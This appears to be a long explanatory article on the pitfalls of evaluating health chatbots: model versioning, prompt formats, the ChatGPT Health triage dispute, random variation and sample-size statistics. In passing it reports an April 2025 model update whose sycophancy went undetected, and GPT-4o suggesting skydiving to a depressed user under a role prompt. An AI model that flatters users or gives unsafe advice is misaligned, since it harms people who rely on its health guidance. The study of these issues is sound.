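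The ChatGPT website has a similar feature, an option called "Latest". When GPT-6 arrived in October 2026, users who had chosen "Latest" moved to it automatically, while those who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed with that model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Two researchers who had both used GPT-5.6 in September, with otherwise identical settings, could therefore have been using different models in October because they had selected it differently.

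### How well the remedies work

The easiest remedy is to report query dates. Shi and colleagues, for example, reported dates between the release of GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May 2026 and its first update on 28 May. If they used Instant, they probably tested the original version.

But a date identifies the model only as reliably as the developer's records do. In late October 2026, OpenAI's log listed GPT-6 Luna as the model for free users, while its help page about the models still listed GPT-5.6 Luna. A researcher who used a free account that month could give the exact date and still not know which model had answered. A date also cannot reveal a gradual release, a trial on selected accounts or a change that the company never announced. Recording the time, the subscription and the model shown on the screen removes some of this doubt.

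Dated snapshots solve the problem of changing weights. Chen and colleagues used them to compare the March and June versions side by side, with the same prompts and temperature. However, faults in the serving software can still affect a test. During Anthropic's serving problems in 2025, a researcher could have specified the right version of Sonnet 4 and still received degraded answers. Providers also retire snapshots eventually, though often later than the version on the website. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left the API unchanged.

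Open weights offer the longest protection against changes to a model. If a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can keep a copy, run it on their own computers and record every setting. Another team can then repeat the test years later, even if the developer has withdrawn the model. The researchers should also save the software that runs the model, because changing it can alter the answers.

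A model's weights alone are not enough to reproduce the chatbot on a company's website. DeepSeek has published the weights of many of its models, but Shi and colleagues still couldn't establish which variant of DeepSeek V4 its website was using. Most chatbots in health studies, including ChatGPT, run on weights that companies keep private.

Researchers can detect changes that the company has not announced by regularly rerunning *a fixed set of check questions*. Some answers will change by chance. In the audit described earlier, about 5% of answers on the websites switched between right and wrong across two runs. With 100 check questions, a team should therefore expect about five switches even if the chatbot is unchanged. If 20 answers switch, something has probably changed. The team should count switches in both directions, because ten new errors and ten new correct answers would leave the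 average score unchanged.

Check questions would have caught the change in GPT-4 in 2023. In a second mathematics test by Chen and colleagues, 67.6% of its final answers differed between the March and June versions. But check questions only detect changes in what they test. OpenAI ran a broad range of tests before releasing the April 2025 update, but none measured sycophancy, so it missed the problem. A set of factual questions about acne or vitamin D would probably have missed it too. A set of check questions for health chatbots should therefore include some where the user is wrong, frightened or asking for reassurance, as well as factual ones.

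Running the check questions both on the website and on a dated snapshot through the API would help to locate a change. If the website's answers change and the snapshot's do not, the cause is probably a change to the product or a new version behind its name. Grok's answers about a pseudo-scientific claim, described earlier, followed this pattern. To learn which layer of the website changed, outsiders would need the developer to disclose more.

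### Repeatable tests and realistic ones

A snapshot makes a test easier to repeat, but patients do not normally use snapshots. For example, an API study of how often ChatGPT-4o referred users to help would have missed most of the referrals that Kirgis and colleagues saw on the website.

The gap may widen as companies add more features to their websites. Since July 2026, OpenAI has let adults in the United States connect their medical records to ChatGPT and ask questions about them. In October it began adding diagrams and interactive tools to some answers. A researcher who sends a plain question through the API and saves the text does not test these features.

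Even on a chatbot's website, researchers face a choice between making a test repeatable and making it realistic. Gu and colleagues turned off memory, personalisation and browsing where they could. This made their test easier to repeat, because the answers depended less on the account and on that day's web pages, but it also made the test less like a conversation with a regular user whose chatbot remembers that she has diabetes and kidney disease. The answers she gets might be safer than those in the study if the chatbot takes her kidney disease into account, or worse if it relies on outdated information.

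Which kind of test is better depends on the question. Researchers who want to know whether giving a chatbot a clinical guideline improves its advice should use a snapshot or open weights, so that only the guideline changes. Those who want to know what advice patients are getting now should test the website with the settings patients use, even though the result will soon be out of date.

A team that wants both can test the website in full and, on the same days, ask a dated snapshot a sample of the same questions. Gu and colleagues put 60 questions to five chatbots, which gave specialists 300 answers to grade. Repeating 15 of those questions through the API would have added 75. Later teams could ask the same snapshots those 15 questions for as long as they remained available, and check whether their own graders were stricter before comparing website results from the two studies.

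## Prompts, conversations and users

A dated snapshot holds the model constant, but researchers still have to decide what to send it. They may change the wording or layout of a question, or add instructions. They may send one message or hold a conversation, and they may write a complete case themselves or use the partial account a real person would give. The table applies each of these changes to one invented question.

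| Form | What the chatbot receives |
|---|---|
| Original question | "I'm 34. An hour ago I suddenly got a terrible headache. My neck is stiff and light hurts my eyes. How soon do I need to be seen?" |
| Different wording and layout | "Age: 34. Symptoms: severe headache, sudden onset 1 hour ago; stiff neck; sensitivity to light. State urgency of assessment." |
| Added instructions | The original question, then "You are an emergency doctor. Reply with one letter: A (stay at home), B (see a doctor within weeks), C (within 24–48 hours) or D (emergency department now)." |
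| Conversation | "I've got a terrible headache. How soon do I need to be seen?" The user gives the other details only if the chatbot asks. |
| Partial account | "I've got a terrible headache and light hurts my eyes. Should I lie down?" |

Rewording the question or adding instructions doesn't change the facts, so the right advice stays the same. In the conversation, the chatbot gets the facts only if it asks for them. The partial account leaves out the sudden onset, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. "Yes, lie down" might be a reasonable answer to that message but dangerous for the person who sent it.

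### Wording and added instructions

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2024) showed that superficial formatting could affect earlier models. Researchers studying health chatbots have looked more at the instructions in a prompt than at its formatting.

*Prompt design in large language model health coaching chatbots* (Incze, Khademioore and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 studies of prompts for health coaching (helping people change habits or manage an illness). Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so the effects may differ in current models. Only three of the 12 involved real users.

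Some prompt changes had large effects. De Jesus and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 write patient instructions for 83 prescription scenarios. When they added the medicines' information leaflets to the prompt, the share of instructions that could lead to incorrect use fell from 37.3% to 16.9%.

A more detailed prompt can also improve one score and worsen another. Reis and colleagues (2024) compared a basic request for medication instructions with one that also asked for clear, personalised and unbiased language. With the detailed prompt, the share of fully adequate instructions rose from 6.7% to 17.3%, but the share that could lead to incorrect use also rose, from 24.0% to 31.7%. Which prompt looks better would therefore depend on whether a team measured only adequacy or only the potential for incorrect use.

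The effect of a role depends on the topic. Campos and colleagues (2025) asked questions in the style of a health professional and of a patient. The professional style generally brought answers closer to clinical guidelines, but the patient style did better on nutrition. Roles can also make advice unsafe. Grabb and colleagues (2023) told GPT-4 to act as a wellness coach with "extreme and creative" solutions, and it suggested skydiving to a user with a history of depression.

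As with the difference between website and API, readers therefore can't correct for an added instruction by subtracting a fixed number of points.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

A 2026 dispute about triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) shows how much a single instruction can matter. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported a test that began two days later.

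The researchers wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that also included findings such as laboratory results. They entered each of these 60 vignettes (short written cases) on the website in 16 variants, which gave 960 answers. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, mentioned obstacles to getting care, or added a misleading remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". In every prompt, the researchers told the chatbot to choose a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), even if it would normally ask a question first.

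In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (51.6%), ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the physicians who had set the correct answers. In all 33, it advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. In borderline cases, the misleading remarks raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the researchers could not rule out meaningful differences.

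According to the *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that real patients would not write such prompts and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely. The researchers replied that requiring it to answer with a letter made the results reproducible and left less room for subjective interpretation. They acknowledged that this requirement might suppress hedged advice, but they did not test other prompts. They also argued that the true rate was unlikely to be lower, because real patients give less complete information than the vignettes did.

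According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, OpenAI objected that the study did not fully reflect how people are meant to use the tool, which it designed for ongoing conversations.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, then measured how much the prompt mattered. They gave six models, through the API, the 60 vignettes without the misleading remarks or obstacles to care. They used either the original text or a version with the same facts rewritten in a patient's voice, and asked for either a letter or a free answer. Two LLM judges, language models that grade other models' answers, converted the free answers into letters.

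| Text of the case | Letter required | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% correct overall; 16.7% under-triage in emergencies | 80.6% correct overall; 35.4% under-triage in emergencies |
| Patient's voice | 84.4% correct overall; 20.8% under-triage in emergencies | 78.7% correct overall; 50.0% under-triage in emergencies |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six points, but the highest rate of under-triage in emergencies was three times the lowest. One of the emergencies was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. When the case gave only symptoms, the free-text answers typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. The judges scored the main recommendation, often as "within 24–48 hours". When the models had to answer the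 same message with one letter, they chose the emergency department all 12 times.

The models wrote new answers for each format, so the experiment cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

In an earlier experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found the opposite effect using their own cases. On an asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25, while two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. In the first version of the paper, the researchers attributed the failures to the format rather than the models' capability. They narrowed that claim after the second experiment.

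The 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health under-triages emergencies in general, because it comes from four vignettes about two illnesses, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. But the retest does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models, outside the product.

In every format, the models usually failed to send the asthma patient without test results to the emergency department. The three physicians in the original study classed this patient as an emergency, but the physician who checked the retest disagreed, and changing the prompt cannot settle which classification is right.

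Neither team tested the ongoing conversations that OpenAI had in mind. In the retest, about 60% of the free answers to the patient-style messages made the advice depend on something the user had yet to check or report, and 37% included a question to the user. A test with one message doesn't show what the chatbot would have advised after the user replied.

Even studies of chatbots built for conversation may not test whether the chatbot keeps track of what the user has already said. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (Jeong, Cha and Suh, 2026) found eight such studies, none of which measured this.

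### Models alone and people using them

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people get good results when they can ask a chatbot as many questions as they like, as they should if conversation solves the problem of missing information. The randomised study collected data from 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024.

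Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members used whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action in each and naming the medical conditions behind that choice. The researchers collected 600 responses per group.

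They also tested the models without people, giving each one the full scenarios and asking it the same two questions. In another test, GPT-4o played the patient and consulted each model.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

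The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people with chatbots, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

Information got lost in both directions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, compared with at least nine in ten when they received the full scenario. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only partial information, and in seven of these the user mentioned more symptoms later. Many users then left a correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, only about a third of them correct, and the conditions users chose were not much more likely to be correct.

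Two people with the headache scenario sent GPT-4o similar messages, but only one said that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, but the chatbot's failure to ask about the onset, as a doctor would have, may have mattered more than any sensitivity to wording.

The scores for models alone and for people using them measure different things. The 94.9% is how often a model can name a relevant condition when doctors have written out the whole case. A developer could use it to check whether the model has the necessary medical knowledge. The under 34.5% is how often people could name a relevant condition after using the model. A health service needs that figure before it recommends a chatbot to the public, along with the control group's result, to see whether the chatbot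 helps at all. Two papers could correctly report these different scores for the same model version, cases and reference standard.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if it named any relevant condition. This favours long lists, and participants named only 1.3 conditions on average. The gap was much smaller for the course of action, where everyone had to pick one of five options, and for Llama 3 that gap could have been due to chance.

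The participants were also acting out illnesses they did not have, and the models are now more than two years old, so a current chatbot may ask better questions. Still, the result weakens OpenAI's objection to the triage test, because being able to converse with a chatbot did not by itself produce good decisions.

Tests without human users did not predict how well people would do with the models. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people who used it for that scenario answered correctly. The simulated patients did better than real people and varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either in all ten runs or in none.

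The chatbot in the ChatGPT Health test was also more accurate when it had more complete information. In cases with one correct answer, it was right 77.9% of the time when the message included findings such as laboratory results, and 54.6% when the message gave only symptoms and history. Most people at home do not have laboratory results to give.

### Easy cases and hard cases

The choice of cases affects a score even when every prompt has the same form. During peer review, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four more emergencies with typical symptoms, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction. ChatGPT Health triaged correctly in all 128 answers. Adding these to the original 64 would have reduced the under-triage rate from 51.6% to 17.2%. The researchers ran the extra test on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main one, and the *Peer Review File* notes that the model may have changed.

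Another team's test of triage in breathing problems produced an even lower figure. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk responses (8%). The cases and the product were both different, so the lower figure does not show that ChatGPT had improved since January.

Comparisons between AI and doctors also depend on which cases are used. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes tests of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents to ask questions, order tests and reach a diagnosis in simulated cases. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.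 The gap fell from 47 points to 33, mainly because the physicians did better.

Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) led with the hard cases, on which the system was more than twice as accurate as the physicians; on the emergency cases, it was 1.7 times as accurate. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese technology report, points out that the study did not include the specialists or multidisciplinary teams who would usually handle the hard cases. The 47-point gap therefore does not show how the system compares with the doctors who would normally treat such patients.

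The physicians' working conditions also matter. Microsoft's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported a score of up to 85% for an earlier version of the system on cases from the same journal. The physicians in that comparison scored 19.9%, about 65 points lower, and could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. Access to reference materials probably explains part of the physicians' later improvement, although the cases and the physicians may also have differed.

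### One standard prompt or many

Researchers could make their results easier to compare by agreeing on a standard prompt. In the triage retest, for example, another team could send the same 60 prompts to six other models because Ramaswamy and colleagues had published them. Those models were correct 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health, a comparison that would have meant little if the prompts had differed.

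Any standard prompt is partly arbitrary and can favour one model over another. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the six models in the retest with the original prompt, at 85.8%, but came fifth, at 76.7%, with free answers to the messages in a patient's voice. No model came first in more than one of the four formats. GPT-5.3 Instant's scores ranged from 74.2% to 86.7% across the formats, while Gemini 3 Flash's ranged only from 77.5% to 81.7%.

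All six models averaged between 80.0% and 82.5% across the four formats. Some of the variation was due to chance, since the researchers ran each case only once or twice per format. Even so, a team that used only one format could easily have named a winner that would not have come first in another.

A standard prompt can mislead researchers even when they compare two versions of the same model. For example, telling GPT-4 to work step by step helped the March 2023 version but barely affected the June version.

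Evaluators can instead try many prompts and report the spread as well as the average. For GPT-5.3 Instant, a paper could report a mean of 81.5% and a range of 74.2% to 86.7% across the four formats. Readers would then know that another model's score of 80% is weak evidence of a difference between the two.

This approach requires evaluators to choose which prompts to include, and a range across prompts that no patient would write is weak evidence of how a chatbot would respond to patients. Rewording a prompt can also accidentally change the case it describes. A physician checked the 60 rewrites that a language model had produced for the triage retest and found that eight had altered the urgency or the content, so the researchers replaced them.

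Real messages are a better source for studies of what patients experience. Bean and colleagues published their data, so other teams can send the participants' opening messages to newer chatbots. They can't simply replay the rest of each conversation, because people's later messages depended on the chatbot's answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance so that, for example, every chatbot that asks how a headache started gets the same reply. That would test whether a chatbot asks the right questions, but not whether a worried person would understand its advice.

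Cost is another obstacle, mainly because people have to grade the answers. Asking 60 questions in five wordings produces 300 answers per chatbot instead of 60. Evaluators can instead assign one of the five wordings to each question at random, so that the overall score reflects all five without extra grading. But each wording then covers only 12 questions, too few to measure the differences between wordings well.

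A reasonable compromise is to use a published standard prompt for every question and to repeat a random subset in several realistic wordings. With 60 questions, repeating 15 of them in four other wordings would add 60 answers per chatbot. Later teams could use the same standard prompt, and the subset would give a rough idea of how much the score depends on its wording. Few early studies made either possible. According to Incze and colleagues, 136 of the 137 studies reviewed by Huo and colleagues did not report how the researchers had developed their prompts.

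## Random variation in answers and small question sets

Two teams can send the same prompt to the same version of a chatbot and get different answers. Their scores also depend on which questions they happened to choose. Both kinds of chance affect small studies more, and most health-chatbot studies are small. A reader needs to know how large a gap between two scores chance alone could produce before looking for other explanations.

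### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A chatbot's answers vary because the software picks each token, a word or part of a word, at random according to the model's probabilities. Suppose that after "For this headache, you should" the probabilities are 60% for "see", 30% for "rest" and 10% for "take". About three answers in ten will continue with "rest". Each later token depends on the text before it, so those answers may give quite different advice from the others.

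The temperature, *T*, changes these probabilities. The software raises each one to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, they become 78%, 20% and 2%. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

Models often give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, which should make the answer the same every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports an experiment in which an open-weight model gave 80 different answers when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

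The variation comes from rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a researcher can't control. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference in the totals can change which one ranks first. When Thinking Machines Lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, however, the best version of this software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

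Some APIs let researchers fix the seed, the number that starts the random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed seed controls the sampling but not the rounding.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that at temperature zero, gpt-4o-mini produced different outputs about a quarter of the time and a small Llama model less than a tenth of the time. Different wording does not always change the score. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Across these combinations, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on a competition with 30 mathematics problems but only 1 point on a set of 500, partly because chance differences average out over more problems.

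### Chance in the choice of questions

Even if a chatbot always answered a given question the same way, its score would depend partly on chance, because the researchers could have chosen other questions. Suppose a chatbot can correctly answer 85% of the questions patients ask about a condition. On a random set of 40, it will answer 34 correctly on average, but it could easily get 31 or 37.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to measure this uncertainty. If a chatbot answers *n* questions once each and gets a proportion *p* right, the standard error of its score is

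SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error is the typical distance between the chatbot's score and the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. It includes random variation from both the choice of questions and the chatbot's answers. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

The standard error is 0.056 for Study A, where 34 of 40 answers were accurate, and 0.065 for Study B, where 35 of 50 were. The standard error of the difference is √(0.056² + 0.065²) = 0.086, so the 95% interval for the 15-point gap runs from about −2 to +32 points. Study B's chatbot could be anywhere from slightly better than Study A's to much worse. Chance alone could explain the gap, even if the two teams had used the same version, prompts and grading rule.

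The formula assumes that the questions are a random sample from a larger population, which is rarely true in health studies. Gu and colleagues, for instance, excluded some requests for individual doses. The standard error does not include the effect of such choices, so the real uncertainty is usually larger.

The uncertainty can also be smaller if readers care only about the questions in the test. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test with published questions, where only the variation in answers matters. Caf and colleagues could say something similar about their 25 acne questions, the ones patients asked most often. But anyone who wants to know how well ChatGPT advises people about acne in general has to allow for the questions the study left out.

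### How many questions a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a study will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. To detect a difference between two chatbots with true scores *p*₁ and *p*₂, each answering its own set of questions, the number needed per chatbot is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 to 80% power. For scores of 85% and 75%, the result is 7.85 × 0.315 / 0.01, or roughly 250 independent questions per chatbot. Detecting a difference half as large requires about four times as many questions.

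Studies the size of A and B would detect a true gap of 15 points only about 40% of the time. An observed gap has to be at least about 17 points to be statistically significant, so studies that detect a true 15-point gap usually overestimate it.

Gu and colleagues chose their 60 questions for clinical coverage and because specialists could feasibly grade the answers. They note that there is no generally accepted formula for the number of prompts in such a study, but they could have made a rough estimate with the formula above, which is a standard one for comparing two proportions. By the method they used, the 95% intervals for the rate of unsafe answers are about 2% to 14% for ChatGPT (3 of 60) and 8% to 26% for Doubao (9 of 60). If the true rates were 5% and 15%, and each chatbot answered a separate set of questions, reliably detecting the difference would take about 140 questions per chatbot.

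Gu and colleagues made better use of their 60 questions by giving the same ones to every chatbot. If the set happens to be hard, all the scores fall, and the difference between any two chatbots changes less than if each had answered different questions. Suppose again that the true scores are 85% and 75%. Only the better chatbot is right on 15% of questions, only the worse one is right on 5%, and both are right or both wrong on the rest. About 150 shared questions would then be enough, compared with 250 different questions for each chatbot. The saving depends on how much the chatbots' errors fall on the same questions.

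Researchers benefit from shared questions only if they compare the chatbots question by question, which a reader cannot do when teams publish only their averages. Item-level data (the individual prompts, answers and scores) would let a later team compare a new chatbot with an old one on each question, provided the grading was the same.

Detecting a small difference between chatbots takes many questions, even when they all answer the same ones. In one example, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference requires 969 questions. The calculation contains an error, and his inputs actually give about 730, but most health studies use far fewer questions than either number.

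### What repeating a question adds

Asking each question several times reduces only part of the uncertainty. Miller splits the variance, the square of the standard error, into a part between questions and a part within them. If researchers ask *n* questions *k* times each,

variance of the score = (*B* + *W*/*k*)/*n*

*B* measures how much the chatbot's success rate differs from question to question, and *W* measures how much its results vary when it answers the same question again. Repeating each question more times shrinks *W*/*k* towards zero but doesn't change *B*, while adding questions reduces the random variation that both terms contribute to the overall score.

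The website audit described earlier gives a rough idea of the sizes of *B* and *W*. Two runs of the same item differed in whether the answer was correct 5.2% of the time, and *W* is half that rate, or 0.026. With a score of 85%, *B* and *W* add up to 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, so *B* is about 0.10. If Study A's chatbot were as consistent as those in the audit, the options would compare as follows.

| Design | Answers to grade | Standard error |
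|---|---|---|
| 40 questions, once each | 40 | 5.6 points |
| 40 questions, three times each | 120 | 5.2 points |
| 40 questions, ten times each | 400 | 5.1 points |
| 120 questions, once each | 120 | 3.3 points |
| 400 questions, once each | 400 | 1.8 points |

Repeating a question helps more when a model's answers to it vary more. In *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 54 difficult emergency cases three times each, at least 24 hours apart. Two emergency physicians scored all 972 answers on a scale from 3 to 15. About 75% of the variance in scores was between a model's repeated answers to the same case, though some of this probably came from the grading, since the two physicians agreed only moderately. With variance split this way, asking each case three times would halve the variance of a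 model's average score, while using three times as many cases would cut it by two thirds.

Asking each question several times helps more when two models answer the same questions, because the comparison has already removed much of the variation in difficulty. Wang measured this on many benchmarks, mostly of programming and mathematics, and found that variation in a model's answers to the same question usually contributed more to the remaining uncertainty than the choice of questions. If two typical models each answered a separate set of 164 programming problems, their scores would have to differ by 11 points before researchers could rule out chance. Giving both models the same problems reduced this to 8 points, as did averaging over repeated answers, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4. Health studies may gain less, since their tasks differ from the ones Wang measured.

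Researchers sometimes count repeated answers to the same question as separate questions when they calculate a standard error. Treating the 75 answers in the acne study as independent, for example, gives its 65.3% result a standard error of 5.5 points. If the three answers to each question always received the same mark, the study would contain only 25 independent results, and the standard error would be 9.5 points. The right figure lies between the two, and anyone with the item-level data can calculate it.

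Variants of a question raise the same problem. The 64 answers behind ChatGPT Health's 51.6% under-triage rate would give a standard error of about 6 percentage points if they were independent, but they came from only four vignettes. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related questions. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, where many questions shared a passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

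Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero to remove *W*, unless the purpose is to study the model at that temperature. On true-or-false questions with one-word answers, a model at temperature zero always gets right a question it previously got right 60% of the time, and always gets wrong one it previously got right 40% of the time. In Miller's example, *W* disappears but *B* triples, so a single run is no more precise than before and repeats no longer help. The average score can change too. A health study at temperature zero also measures answers that patients on the website may not get.

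### Stable averages and unstable answers

Repeating a test can show how often a chatbot changes its answers, which an average score hides. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, researchers gave GPT-3.5 the same 335 questions five times. From one attempt to the next, it gave the same response to only 67% to 79% of the questions, but its score stayed between 60% and 62% because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

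More recent health studies have found greater consistency, though they measure it differently. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* (2026) compared three runs of 408 classifications about patients awaiting knee replacements, and any two runs agreed on 95.1% to 96.6% of them. In *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome* (2026), on a poorly understood male pelvic condition, researchers asked ChatGPT 16 questions twice, four days apart, and 14 answers (87.5%) kept the same accuracy rating. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 64% to 97%. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* (2026) rated the consistency of answers about bone stress injuries from 1 to 3, and ChatGPT averaged 2.56 and Copilot 1.89. Readers can't convert these scores into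 a percentage of unchanged ratings, so the three studies' results can't be combined.

A stricter approach is to count a model as successful only if it is right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did this with 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The researchers collected six answers per prompt from each of 18 models. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. From the same answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each of a family's four variants four times. On this measure, the five best averaged 86%.

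Most of that drop came from requiring success on all four variants. Requiring four correct answers to the same prompt lowered the top five models' scores by only 0.3 to 1.9 points, to about 95.5% on average. If failures on the variants were independent, a model that passed each one 95.5% of the time would pass all four about 83% of the time (0.955⁴), close to the 86% that Kelly and colleagues found. Small error rates on individual prompts are therefore enough to explain most of the result.

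The stricter measure also separates models with similar average scores. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

The researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the 86% is not an estimate of how reliable these models are on everyday or medical questions. But the design would suit health questions, because a study that asks about a numb foot in only one wording can't show whether the chatbot would give safe advice to someone who described it slightly differently.

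### Rare dangerous answers

A chatbot that gives dangerous advice once in a hundred answers can still have an excellent average score, and a study that asks each question once will often miss the dangerous answers. Liu and colleagues classed 44 of their 972 answers (4.5%) as dangerous. These came from 34 combinations of a case and a model, and in 31 of them the model gave a dangerous answer in only one or two of the three rounds. On average, a single round would have revealed only about 15 of the 34. GPT-5.1 gave 12 dangerous answers, each on a different case. The physicians' imperfect agreement may account for some of these changes between rounds, as it may for the variance in the scores.

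A chatbot that gives no dangerous answers in a small test may still give them at a substantial rate. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the rate that makes this probability 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. A chatbot with no dangerous answers in 60 trials could therefore have a true rate of about 5%. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials with no dangerous answers.

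*Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* (2026), a study of advice about a childhood bleeding disorder, recommends repeating high-risk prompts at least three to five times. This is enough to catch a chatbot that usually gives dangerous advice, but five safe answers in a row are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, and three with a rate as high as 63%. These figures come from the exact formula because the approximation 3/*n* is too rough for such small numbers.

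What counts as a trial depends on the claim. Asking one question 300 times without a failure supports an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate for that question only. If 300 different questions are each asked once without a failure, the same limit applies to the average failure rate across similar questions, although one of them could still be far more dangerous than the rest. ChatGPT Health triaged the four extra emergencies correctly in all 128 answers, which supports a limit of about 2.3% for those cases, but four cases provide little evidence about emergencies in general.

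Comparing two low rates is even harder. Distinguishing a 1% rate of dangerous answers from a 2% rate with 80% power takes about 2,300 questions per chatbot, nine times as many as distinguishing 85% accuracy from 75%. The chatbot with the 2% rate would give 10,000 more dangerous answers for every million questions.

Researchers can find more failures for the same effort by concentrating on questions where they expect them, such as those about drug doses in kidney disease. The failure rate they measure applies only to those questions and will usually be higher than the rate patients encounter. To estimate that rate, researchers would also need to know how often patients ask each kind of question, and companies hold most of that information.

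## Who grades the answers, and against what

The calculations above treat each answer as either acceptable or not, but someone has to decide which it is. To do this, a research team chooses a reference standard, defines the quality it wants to measure, picks a scale, recruits graders and turns their ratings into a headline number. Each choice can change that number even when the chatbot's answers stay the same.

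### Five choices behind one number

Most early studies used the investigators' own opinion as the reference standard, but the same answer can score very differently even under two written standards. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) took 79 health conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, and prepared two sets of grading criteria. One set was machine-translated into Japanese, and the other was checked and adapted to Japanese medicine by physicians.

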